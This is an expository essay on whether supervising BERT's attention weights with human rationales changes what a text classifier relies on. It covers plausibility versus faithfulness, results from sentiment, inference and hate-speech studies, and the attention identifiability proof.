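# Why supervised attention over contextualized token representations may not constrain model computation

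## Attention supervision and what it would mean to constrain a model

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "hateful" or "harmless" for a social media post. Many current classifiers are transformers, neural networks that hold a vector for each word and repeatedly update these vectors by averaging across words. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that gives one position's share of the average computed for another. Researchers can print these weights next to the words, so a high weight can look like a sign that the model based its prediction on that word.

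Attention supervision turns this reading into a training method. Annotators mark the words that justify a label, called the human rationale, and an extra term in the training objective pulls the attention weights toward those words. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, describe the hope that a model relying on the cues a human would use should cope better with new kinds of text and lean less on accidental patterns in its training data. The idea predates its use in transformers. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, applied it to an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes words in order. It is still used, particularly for hate speech, where Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, compare several versions of it.

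### One transformer layer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed the transformer for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Most work on attention supervision starts from BERT, a transformer language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained on books and Wikipedia and then adapted to tasks such as classification. BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special token, [CLS], in front of them. Each token starts as the sum of three vectors, which represent its identity, its position and the sentence it belongs to. In the smaller of BERT's two published sizes, each token's vector has 768 numbers, and twelve layers update all the vectors in turn.

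Each layer contains twelve attention units, or heads. A head multiplies every token's current vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ is a raw score for how much $i$ should take from $j$. The head divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key (64 in this model), because dot products of long vectors tend to be large and large scores make training slow. A softmax then exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by their sum, which makes them positive numbers that add up to 1. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, this is

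$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV.$$

Row $i$ of $A$ holds the attention weights of position $i$, and row $i$ of $AV$ is the average of the value vectors under those weights. The weights come from queries and keys, while the content comes from the values, so a weight determines how much a position contributes but not what it contributes. In the first layer, a value vector depends on only one token. From the second layer on, the head computes it from a contextualized representation, a vector that earlier layers have already updated with information from other tokens.

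The layer joins the outputs of its twelve heads end to end and multiplies the result by a further matrix to get back to 768 numbers. It then adds its own input, unchanged, to that result. This path around the heads is the residual connection. After a rescaling step comes the feed-forward step, which in Vaswani and colleagues' version is

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2,$$

again with a residual connection around it and another rescaling. The feed-forward step treats each position separately, so the heads are the only place in the layer where anything passes from one token to another.

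After the twelfth layer, the classifier takes only the vector at the [CLS] position as input. Devlin and colleagues call this vector $C$ and compute the label probabilities as $\text{softmax}(CW^T)$, where $W$ has one row per label. The [CLS] token starts out the same for every text, so any information $C$ carries about a particular review must have reached that position through some head in some layer. In the last layer, only the [CLS] row of each head's $A$ can affect the label, because the classifier discards the final vectors at all other positions.

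### From marked words to a training loss

A rationale usually comes as a list of zeros and ones, $e_i = 1$ if the annotator marked token $i$ and 0 otherwise. Attention weights add up to 1 and such a list generally does not, so researchers convert it first. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, divide by the number of marked tokens:

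$$d_i = \frac{e_i}{\sum_k e_k}.$$

Their task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example, the first sentence describes a wet brown dog that swims towards the camera, and the second describes a dog sleeping in his bed. The annotator explained that these contradict each other because a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. The marked words are "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". Since "dog" appears in both sentences, there are four marked tokens, each with a target weight of a quarter.

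Others apply a softmax to the zeros and ones. For the review "I hate this movie" with "hate" marked, Herrewijnen and colleagues show a softmax target of about 0.48 on "hate" and 0.17 on each of the other three words. A model that matched this target would still place more than half of its attention weight outside the rationale. In a text of twenty tokens with one marked word, the marked word would get only about an eighth of the weight. Dividing by the number of marked words instead puts the whole target on the rationale, which makes it the stricter version and the fairer one to examine when asking whether supervision can constrain a model at all.

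Training then minimises a sum of two terms,

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \cdot L_{\text{attention}}.$$

The classification loss $L_{\text{class}}$ is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct label. The attention loss $L_{\text{attention}}$ is low when the supervised weights are close to the target, with closeness measured by squared error, absolute error or KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another). Stacey and colleagues use squared error. For one supervised head and a text of $n$ tokens, that is

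$$L_{\text{attention}} = (a_1 - d_1)^2 + (a_2 - d_2)^2 + \dots + (a_n - d_n)^2.$$

Here $a_i$ is the head's attention weight from [CLS] to token $i$. When Stacey and colleagues supervise several heads, they average this sum over the heads. The factor $\lambda$ scales the attention loss. They settled on 1.0 for BERT. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) uses 10, and *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.001. These values are not directly comparable, because the size of the attention loss varies with its formula and with the length of the texts. Still, a small $\lambda$ can leave the attention loss with very little effect on training, so readers can't tell how strong the supervision was just from a paper's statement that it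 "supervised attention".

The supervised weights are usually those of [CLS], often only in the last layer. Researchers agree less on how many heads and layers to include. Stacey and colleagues got their best results from supervising three heads of the last layer, and left the rest unsupervised so that different heads could keep different roles. Eilertsen and colleagues supervise one head in layer 8, having found that layers 6 to 11 gave much the same results. The BERT model in both studies has 144 heads, so the attention loss sets a target for three of them in the first study and one in the second. Some researchers supervise every head in every layer, but this is not standard.

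Rationales are needed only during training. At test time the model receives just the text, and the researcher treats the [CLS] attention weights as the model's explanation.

### A running example

A short positive film review might contain the word "great" and end in "!", and an annotator might mark only "great". If exclamation marks appear mostly in positive reviews in the training data, the "!" is a spurious cue, because it predicts the label in this dataset but has nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film.

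Real token vectors have hundreds of entries, and few of those entries have a plain meaning. For the example two will do, one for sentiment and one for punctuation. Before the first layer,

- "great" is the vector (1, 0);
- "!" is the vector (0, 1).

We can ignore the other words of the review. The target distribution gives "great" a weight of 1 and "!" a weight of 0.

### Matching the rationale and relying on it

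Saying that attention supervision succeeded can mean two things. The weak claim is that the attention weights match the rationale, so that [CLS] gives nearly all of its weight to "great" on reviews not seen in training. The strong claim is that the prediction depends on the rationale words and not on others, so that "great" affects the label and "!" does not. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) treats the first as necessary but not sufficient for showing the second.

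Checking the weak claim requires only the attention weights and test texts with rationales. One common score is the chance that a randomly chosen rationale token has a higher weight than a randomly chosen token outside the rationale. Another counts a text as a match when the highest-weighted words and the rationale words overlap by more than half. On the second kind of score, Eilertsen and colleagues report 0.54 for their supervised model and 0.13 for the attention weights of an ordinary BERT, so the weak claim can hold to a good degree.

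The strong claim is about reliance, and to observe reliance one has to change the text and watch the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven data sets with human rationales, define two such measurements. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that the model gives to its predicted label $j$ on text $x$, and $r$ for a set of words offered as the reason. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

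The comprehensiveness score measures how much the model's confidence in its prediction drops when the words in $r$ are deleted, and should be high if the prediction depended on them. The sufficiency score measures the drop when only those words are kept, and should be low if they were enough for the prediction. In DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, $r$ is the model's own explanation, for instance its highest-weighted tokens. Testing the strong claim directly requires using the human rationale as $r$, because the model's explanation matches the human rationale only to the extent that the weak claim holds.

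The distinction between the weak and strong claims follows an older one between plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to humans and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. The weak claim amounts to saying that the attention weights are plausible. If the strong claim also holds, the weights are roughly faithful too, since they indicate the words the model used. If it fails, the weights on "great" are plausible but unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg think may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

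A model can have a faithful explanation and still rely on poor features. For example, a classifier trained without attention supervision might rely on "!" and also give "!" most of its attention weight. Its attention would then explain its predictions faithfully, but "!" would still be a poor basis for them. Attention supervision aims to stop the model from relying on such features, which is a more ambitious goal than making the explanation faithful.

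Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that nobody can test faithfulness against human annotations, because annotations record what a person thinks the model ought to use. Attention supervision trains a model's attention to match such annotations, so a closer match is weak evidence of anything beyond the success of that training. Vargas and colleagues describe their supervised model's explanations as "inherently interpretable". By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, that claim still needs a test, regardless of how the model was trained.

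An explanation can match human rationales better than another and still score lower on comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues compared two explanations of the same classifier, trained without attention supervision, on the film reviews in their benchmark. One was the classifier's attention weights, and the other came from LIME, a method that estimates each word's importance by altering the text and recording how the output shifts. The attention weights agreed better with the human rationales (0.42 against 0.28) but scored lower on comprehensiveness (0.13 against 0.19). Supervising attention does not obviously raise comprehensiveness. In Eilertsen and colleagues' supervised model, the match with the rationale rose fourfold over ordinary BERT, while comprehensiveness went from 0.45 to 0.42 and sufficiency improved from 0.06 to −0.01. The comparison between these two models is imperfect because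 the deleted words are each model's own top-weighted words, but it gives little reason to think that what the model relies on changed as much as its attention weights did.

Deletion tests can also miss a model's reliance on a cue. If a model has learned that either "great" or "!" is enough for a confident "positive", deleting one leaves the probability high because the other remains. Sufficiency then looks excellent and the "!" looks harmless, although the model would still use it. Replacing "great" with "dull" while keeping the "!" puts the cues in conflict, and a prediction that stays positive reveals the reliance on "!". Herrewijnen and colleagues built a data set on this principle, adding "!" to positive training reviews and "?" to negative ones, then swapping the marks in the test reviews.

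No single metric can establish whether a model relies on a word. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Removing words may also produce text unlike anything in the training data, which makes the model's response hard to interpret. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats every current test of faithfulness as a proxy with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, and the strong claim is best read that way because a model can rely on "!" a little.

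Rationales are also often incomplete, because annotators mark enough words to justify the label but not all the words that would, as DeYoung and colleagues note. Annotators also disagree with one another. In the English hate-speech collection that Muscato and colleagues use, agreement on rationales is only 0.49, where 1 is perfect. If a reviewer wrote "great" and "superb" and the annotator marked only "great", a model that used both words would technically violate the strong claim, even though both words justify the label. Relying on something like "!" would be the violation that matters. The rationale in the running example is complete, so it avoids this problem.

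Training lowers $L_{\text{attention}}$ directly, which establishes the weak claim. The strong claim, which researchers dispute, would have to follow as a consequence. The attention loss depends only on the supervised weights, so two models with identical supervised weights have the same attention loss, even if one relies on "!" and the other does not. For attention supervision to constrain what a model computes, a low loss on both terms would have to rule out the model that relies on "!", or training would at least have to favor the other model reliably.

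## The case that supervised attention changes what a model uses

Supporters of attention supervision can accept that a model with a low attention loss could still rely on "!". They argue that training tends not to produce such a model, starting from the role of attention weights inside a head.

### Why moving the weights should change the prediction

Imagine a classifier that printed a list of reasons next to each label. Training could improve the lists without affecting how the model arrives at its labels. Attention weights are different, because the head uses them to compute its output. In the running example, take a first-layer head whose value vectors equal the token vectors, and suppose [CLS] gives a weight of 0.3 to "great" and 0.7 to "!". The output is

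$$0.3\,(1,0) + 0.7\,(0,1) = (0.3,\ 0.7).$$

Once the weights match the rationale, the output is (1, 0), and this head passes on no information about punctuation. In general, moving attention weight $\epsilon$ from "!" to "great" changes the output by $\epsilon\,(v_{\text{great}} - v_{!})$, which is zero only if the two value vectors are equal. When several weights change at once, their effects can cancel, but an arbitrary change normally alters the output that later layers receive.

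A comparison by Zhong and colleagues fits this reasoning. The task was to read a sentence about two parties and decide whether the first is good or bad for the second. An LSTM with unsupervised attention got 80.4% right. Training it to predict the annotators' marked words as an extra output raised accuracy to 85.1%, while training its attention weights on the same words instead raised accuracy to 88.7%. Attention training also did better in their three other comparisons, even though they had tuned the extra-output version more carefully.

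The attention loss also affects more of the model than the supervised head. Write $s_j$ for the score that the softmax turns into the weight $a_j$, and $d_j$ for the target weight. If KL divergence from the target measures the mismatch, then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{attention}}}{\partial s_j} = a_j - d_j.$$

The gradient is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for "great" and +0.7 for "!", so a training step raises the score of "great" and lowers the score of "!". Each score is a scaled dot product of a query and a key, which the head computes from the output vectors of the layer below. The gradient therefore reaches every parameter that helped produce those vectors, including the value matrices and feed-forward weights of all lower layers. When Stacey and colleagues supervise the last layer of BERT, the attention loss trains parts of all eleven layers underneath.

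This matters because the whole model depends on the lower layers. To give "great" a high weight in a review it has never seen, the model needs a vector at that position that distinguishes the word from words that do not justify a label. Other heads use the same vectors, so they may come to use the distinction too.

This argument has limits. The attention loss does not depend on the supervised head's value matrix, any later layer or the classifier, so it sends them no gradient. Eilertsen and colleagues number BERT's layers from 0 and supervise layer 8, so the three layers above it learn only from the classification loss. A lower layer can also learn to make "great" easy to find while still passing on everything it carries about "!", because dropping that information would not reduce the attention loss any further.

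Supporters can reply that training may not produce a bypass just because one is possible. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued similarly when they defended attention as a form of explanation. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and usually lasts a few passes over the data. If the supervised head already supplies enough information to get the label right, the classification loss is low, and little gradient remains to build a separate route for "!". However, BERT has many other heads, and some may carry "!" to [CLS] before fine-tuning begins, which weakens this reply. Experiments are needed to determine whether training leaves such routes alone, strengthens them or lets them fade.

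### An early success and an early failure

Zhong and colleagues' network is a favorable place to look for the effect because it has a single set of attention weights, and the classifier's only input is the average those weights produce. It lacks BERT's residual connections and extra heads. The researchers also measured faithfulness using a test of word importance that did not depend on attention. They masked each word in turn, found the one whose removal lowered the model's confidence most, and checked how high the attention weights ranked it.

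On the good-for/bad-for sentences, both plausibility and faithfulness improved:

- The annotator's word went from 8th place in the attention ranking, on average, to between 1st and 2nd.
- The most influential word went from about 8th place to 2nd when the prediction was correct, and from about 9th to 3rd when it was wrong.

A hundred rationales were enough to produce most of this gain. Before supervision, the attention weights performed worse than a random ranking. For example, in "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the unsupervised model attended to "Medicare" and the supervised one to "hurt".

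This is probably the supporters' best direct evidence, but the masking test compares attention with influence only within each model. If a model had always depended on "hurt" while attending to other words, moving its attention to "hurt" would produce the same improvement. The higher accuracy suggests that something besides attention changed, but it does not show that the influential words changed.

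The second data set, news text with annotated opinions, gave a different result. Supervision made the attention more plausible to crowdworkers, who preferred it as an explanation in 34.7% of comparisons and preferred the unsupervised attention in 18.0%, with the rest draws. But it still took about 17 words, in order of attention weight, to reach the most influential one. The words ranked above it held 0.69 of the total weight, where a random ranking would give about 0.5. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the attention was plausible but not faithful. They suspected that the annotations were the cause, since these averaged more than four words and included fillers such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". They also conceded that a model might have a pathway to its prediction separate from attention.

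Accuracy on the news data still rose by 6.3 points. Attention supervision can therefore improve a classifier without making its attention weights a reliable guide to what it uses, which complicates using accuracy as evidence for the strong claim.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

One advantage of accuracy is that we can measure it without looking at attention weights. If supervision makes a model rely less on accidental patterns, it should improve accuracy most on texts where those patterns lead to wrong predictions.

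Stacey and colleagues tested this on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the known flaw that models can often guess the label from the second sentence alone. They trained BERT on about 550,000 pairs and averaged the results over 25 runs. Supervising attention raised accuracy from 89.77% to 90.17% on the ordinary test set, and from 79.36% to 80.15% on a hard subset of pairs that a model shown only the second sentence had got wrong. Supporters would predict the larger gain on the hard pairs, and the supervised model also put more attention on the first sentence and less on punctuation. But the gap between the ordinary and hard test sets shrank only from 10.4 points to 10.0, so most of the extra difficulty of the hard pairs remained.

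The gains carried over to some other data sets. They were a little under one point on MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, and 1.6 points on HANS, which is built to defeat simple shortcuts based on sentence structure. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult data set, accuracy fell slightly. DeBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, gained only 0.1 points on SNLI.

When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target weights within each sentence, the model did worse than one with no attention supervision (89.50% on the ordinary test set). The benefit here thus depended on which words the annotators chose, although random targets have produced gains elsewhere. The researchers also supervised each final-layer head alone, ranked the heads by how much this helped, and then supervised the best 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 together. Supervising the best three worked best. Supervising the average of all the heads was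 nearly as good, with 79.90% on the hard pairs and practically the same accuracy on MultiNLI, so picking heads had a real but modest advantage on SNLI.

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, found that attention supervision improved accuracy more on unfamiliar kinds of text than on the kind used in training. They trained a transformer on short film reviews and also tested it on other kinds of review. Supervising attention with a squared-error loss raised accuracy from 94.2% to 94.7% on the short film reviews, from 92.1% to 94.7% on restaurant reviews, and from 89.8% to 95.8% on long film reviews. These figures are averages of three runs. Without attention supervision, accuracy on the long reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so some of the gain there may come from one bad run.

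Joshi and colleagues got similar results on the long reviews when they instead supervised each token's input multiplied by its gradient, which estimates how sensitive the prediction is to that token. On sentence pairs from MultiNLI, this method scored 54.2, compared with 48.6 for attention supervision with the same loss and 46.2 for the unsupervised model. Human rationales evidently help models generalize, but supervising attention is not always the most effective way to use them.

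### Hate speech and the separate scores

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced the English hate-speech dataset used in most current work on the subject. It contains about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, each labeled hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators marked five or six of the roughly 23 tokens in a typical hateful or offensive post. To get target weights, Mathew and colleagues averaged the annotators' marks and applied a softmax with an adjustable temperature. A plain softmax leaves much of the weight on unmarked words, and adjusting the temperature can concentrate it on the marked ones. For normal posts, they spread the target evenly over all the tokens.

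Eilertsen and colleagues later compared these models with their own. In the table, "match" is the score based on an overlap of more than half with the rationale. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

| Model and attention training | Match | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, no supervision | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Recurrent network, supervised by Mathew and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
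| BERT, no supervision | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| BERT, supervised by Mathew and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| BERT, supervised by Eilertsen and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.42 | −0.01 |

None of the three supervised models improved on plausibility and both faithfulness scores together. Mathew and colleagues' recurrent network became more plausible, while its faithfulness stayed flat or got slightly worse. Their BERT improved on neither, so even the weak claim fails for it on this score. Eilertsen and colleagues' BERT became far more plausible. They also describe its explanations as more faithful, but only the sufficiency score supports this when compared with ordinary BERT.

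Mathew and colleagues give supporters evidence that attention supervision changes a model's predictions. Hate-speech classifiers often treat any mention of a minority group as a sign of hate. One measure in their study scores how well a model separates toxic posts from normal ones when the posts mention a given group. With attention supervision, this score rose from 0.76 to 0.81 for BERT and from 0.65 to 0.69 for the recurrent network. The gains are consistent with the models depending less on group names.

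Eilertsen and colleagues did not see the same thing. They trained versions of their model with the attention loss multiplied by values from 0 to 100, and the match with human rationales rose from 0.02 to 0.57. The measure for posts that mention a group stayed between 0.71 and 0.72, and the overall classification score (macro F1, where 1 is perfect) stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 with no clear trend. They present this stability as a benefit, because explanations improved without lowering performance, but it counts somewhat against the strong claim. A model could switch to different words and keep the same overall scores, but one might expect such a large change in attention to have some effect on which posts it gets right.

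The individual examples are mixed as well. One post compares refugees to rabid foxes, and annotators labeled it hate speech. The supervised model gave that label a probability of 39%, up from 7% without supervision, but still predicted "offensive". In another post, the speaker uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly way. The supervised head put 99% of its weight on the slur, and the model correctly classified the post as normal. Evidently the model used the context, but a reader who saw only the weights would probably have guessed the opposite label.

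Muscato and colleagues returned to this method in 2026 with several new versions of the targets. Their plausibility and faithfulness scores for the original version match Eilertsen and colleagues' published averages to three decimals in both English and Portuguese. However, they trained with a single fixed seed, whereas the earlier figures average five, so they may well have copied the scores instead of measuring them again, and the agreement shouldn't count as a replication. In one new version, any word marked by at least one annotator counted as part of the rationale. The match with the majority's rationale fell from 0.54 to 0.48, while comprehensiveness rose slightly from 0.417 to 0.428. Another version, trained on the annotators' averaged marks and labels with KL divergence for both losses, had a match of 0.53 and comprehensiveness of 0.41, both slightly below the original version's.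 Neither change to the targets therefore improved both plausibility and comprehensiveness.

Muscato and colleagues also used a gentler form of the comprehensiveness test, which fades each token in proportion to its attention weight instead of deleting it. They compared the method with masked rationale prediction, in which BERT first learns to fill in missing rationale marks and only then learns to classify. On the English posts, masked rationale prediction matched the human rationales much less closely (0.14 against 0.54) but scored better on the gentler test (0.65 against 0.44). On Portuguese comments, it did worse on both measures. All the models in this comparison had trained on rationales, so these results can't show whether attention supervision made a model more faithful than it would have been without it.

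### Supervising heads that already locate the evidence

None of these text studies first established that the supervised heads mattered to the prediction. Stacey and colleagues chose heads by how much supervising them improved accuracy. Eilertsen and colleagues found that any of the twelve heads in their layer could learn to match the rationale about equally well, with a match of 0.53 to 0.55 in every case. A good match is therefore weak evidence that the model depends on the supervised head.

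In *Look at Where You Think*, Wang, Wu and Wang (2026) checked this more carefully in a model that answers questions about images. The model turns a photograph into thousands of visual tokens and writes out its reasoning before it answers. They ranked 128 heads by how strongly each attended to the part of the image that contained the answer. Switching off the top four reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 60.3%, while switching off four random heads from the same layers left it at 73.5%. The model therefore depended on the chosen heads before any supervision.

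They then supervised the top ten attention heads. Wherever the model's reasoning included a visual fact, such as the color of a kite, an extra loss trained these heads to attend more to the kite than to an equally large piece of background. The model was first fine-tuned on its own correct answers, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. With the attention loss in both stages, accuracy reached 76.6%. A control that used it only in fine-tuning reached 75.7%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 2.2 points, so this gap could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the fine-tuning stage, where adding the attention loss raised accuracy after identical reinforcement learning by 1.8 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 2.9.

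The fine-tuning result also bears on the gradient argument. Wang and colleagues let the attention loss change only the query matrices of the ten heads, so lower layers received no gradient from it. Accuracy still improved, which suggests that redirecting a head can help by itself if the model already depends on what the head retrieves. A rival method that supervised the average of all heads in a layer reached only 73.6%, slightly below the untrained model, although it differed in other ways.

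For text classifiers this is indirect evidence at best. The answer to a question about a kite's color is in one part of the picture, and Wang and colleagues checked that the visual tokens there still carried it. The model did as well with only those tokens as with the whole image (60.7% against 60.1%), but scored 38.0% with an equal number of tokens from elsewhere. A head in a late layer of BERT, by contrast, works with vectors that already contain information from the rest of the text, so attending to the position of "great" need not mean using only the word "great". The image model also uses the visual tokens at many points in its reasoning, whereas BERT's classifier uses a single [CLS] vector. Still, the finding is a reason to test heads before supervising them, which researchers could do in a text classifier with the same kind of ablation.

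### Judging the weights by the weights

Most of the explanation scores in the text studies come from the attention weights that the researchers trained. Agreement with human rationales is close to what the attention loss already measures. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency do test the model's predictions, but the supervised weights determine which words to delete, so these scores can change even if the model still relies on the same words. Muscato and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not reflect a model's reasoning and leave other ways of finding the words important to the model to future work.

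Zhong and colleagues' masking test is one exception. Another is a set of scores for Mathew and colleagues' models that uses LIME instead of attention to pick out the important words. Supervision raised the word-level overlap between the recurrent network's attention and the human rationales from 0.37 to 0.51. When LIME picked out the words, the overlap rose only from 0.39 to 0.41 in the same network and fell from 0.47 to 0.45 in BERT. LIME is an imperfect estimate of which words a model relies on, but on these figures the recurrent network's attention moved toward the annotators' words much more than its reliance did.

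## Different attention weights can give the same output

A head's output is a weighted average, and different sets of weights can give the same average. If training moved a head's weights onto the rationale without changing its output on any text, the attention loss would fall, but the model would compute what it computed before, including any use of "!". *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that on long enough texts many sets of weights give the same output. The paper calls attention weights identifiable if the head's output uniquely determines them.

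### The proof

Take a text of $d_s$ tokens and a head whose value vectors have length $d_v$, which is 64 in BERT. After averaging, the layer multiplies the head's output $AV$ by that head's part of the output matrix, $H$. With $T = VH$, the head contributes $AT$ to the layer. Each token has one row of $T$, written $t_j$. If $a$ is the row of weights for [CLS], the head's contribution at that position is

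$$aT = a_1 t_1 + a_2 t_2 + \dots + a_{d_s} t_{d_s}.$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. Here $T = E\,W^V H$, where $E$ holds the layer's input vectors ($d_s \times 768$), $W^V$ is the value matrix ($768 \times 64$) and $H$ is $64 \times 768$. A product cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors, so

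$$\text{rank}(T) \le \min(d_s, d_v).$$

A change $\tilde{a}$ to the weights leaves the output the same if $\tilde{a}T = 0$, because then $(a + \tilde{a})T = aT$. These changes form the null space of $T$. By the rank-nullity theorem, its dimension is $d_s - \text{rank}(T)$, which is at least $d_s - d_v$ when the text has more than $d_v$ tokens. With $d_v = 64$, a text of 100 tokens has at least 36 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the head's output.

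A softmax cannot produce some of these changed weights, because its outputs are always positive and add up to 1. The sum stays at 1 only if the entries of $\tilde{a}$ add up to 0, a condition Brunner and colleagues impose by adding a column of ones to $T$. The new matrix $[T, \mathbf{1}]$ has rank at most $d_v + 1$, so at least $d_s - d_v - 1$ directions remain, or 35 for the text of 100 tokens.

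Positivity removes none of these directions and only limits how far the weights can move. A softmax gives every token a weight above zero, so a small enough step in any direction keeps all the weights positive. The largest allowed step along $\tilde{a}$ is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{i:\ \tilde{a}_i < 0} \frac{a_i}{-\tilde{a}_i}.$$

Every step between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$ gives a different set of valid weights with the same output, which makes infinitely many.

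For example, three tokens might have the single numbers 0, 1 and 2 as their value vectors. Then $d_v = 1$, and the formula leaves $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$ direction in which the weights can change without changing the output. That direction is $(1, -2, 1)$, since its entries add up to 0 and its weighted sum of the values is $0 - 2 + 2 = 0$. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give an output of $0.2 + 0.8 = 1$. Subtracting 0.3 times $(1, -2, 1)$ gives the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The output is still $0.8 + 0.2 = 1$, although the middle token now has the highest weight instead of the lowest.

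For shorter texts, the output can determine the weights. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) includes a procedure that recovers the weights of a one-layer, one-head attention model from its outputs. The procedure uses one more token than a value vector has entries, which makes $[T, \mathbf{1}]$ a square matrix. If that matrix has an inverse, appending a 1 to each output and multiplying by the inverse recovers the weights. For a BERT head, the weights can be unique only for texts of up to 65 tokens.

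### Moving the weight onto the rationale

To satisfy attention supervision, the alternative weights would have to fall on the rationale. Brunner and colleagues do not discuss supervision, so the condition below is derived from their setup.

Hold $T$ fixed and suppose that all the weight moves to a set $R$ of rationale tokens. The new output is an average of the vectors $t_i$ for the tokens in $R$, with positive weights that add up to 1. The points one can reach with such averages are the convex hull of those vectors: a line segment for two tokens, a triangle for three. The weights can therefore move entirely onto the rationale without changing the output only if

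$$aT \in \text{conv}\{t_i : i \in R\}.$$

In the three-token example, the output is 1. If the annotator marked the middle token, whose value is 1, supervision could move all the weight there without changing the output. This isn't possible for the first token, whose value is 0. The weights that preserve the output are $(0.4 + s,\ 0.2 - 2s,\ 0.4 + s)$, and the second weight falls to zero when the first reaches 0.5. Supervision could therefore raise the first token's weight from 0.4 to at most 0.5 without changing the output.

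This condition is hard to meet for real rationales. The hull of $k$ points has at most $k - 1$ dimensions, while BERT's value vectors have 64. The five or six marked tokens of a typical hateful post have a hull of at most five dimensions, and an average over the whole post would lie in it only by coincidence. If the target also fixes each marked token's share, as it does when Stacey and colleagues divide the weight equally, the output has to match one point in the hull. In a long text, many different weights can give the same output, but almost none of them put all the weight on a short rationale.

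Two weightings can also give the same output on one text while relying on a token to different degrees. Suppose the third token in the example is replaced with a word whose value is 0, and the weights stay the same. Under (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) the output falls from 1 to 0.2, but under (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) it falls only to 0.8. The second weighting therefore makes the output depend much less on the third token, which is the effect that supporters of supervision want. Equal reliance would require the outputs to agree on the altered text as well.

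Training can loosen the limit by changing $T$. If it moved the first token's value from 0 to 1, all the weight could go to that token and the output would still be 1. In the running example, the head's output was (0.3, 0.7) before supervision, and training could turn the value vector of "great" into (0.3, 0.7). In the first layer, however, the value vector of "great" in a given position does not depend on whether the review ends in "!", so the output of a head with all its weight on "great" would contain no information about the "!". In a later layer, the output could contain that information if the vector at the position of "great" already did. Brunner and colleagues measured strong mixing of this kind in BERT. Changing $T$ can thus preserve the old reliance on the "!", but only if such mixing has occurred, which is a separate argument from the null space.

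### Most supervised texts are too short

The theorem applies only to texts with more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions, and many data sets in this field consist of short texts. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) lists average lengths for several of them, and Mathew and colleagues report an average of 23.4 tokens for HateXplain. The last column below is the average length minus 65, or zero if the average is below 65.

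| Data set | Average tokens | Directions that leave a BERT head's output unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 19 | 0 |
| HateXplain (social media posts) | 23 | 0 |
| AG News (news articles) | 36 | 0 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 115 | 50 |
| IMDb (full film reviews) | 179 | 114 |

BERT's token counts are somewhat higher because it splits some words into pieces and adds special tokens, but a typical post would stay below 65 tokens even if its count doubled. A few posts may be longer. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) describes supervising six heads in BERT's last layer on HateXplain with a limit of 128 tokens, which allows posts longer than 65. Padding short posts up to the limit would not add any freedom to change the attention weights without changing the output, since the model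 gives padding no weight.

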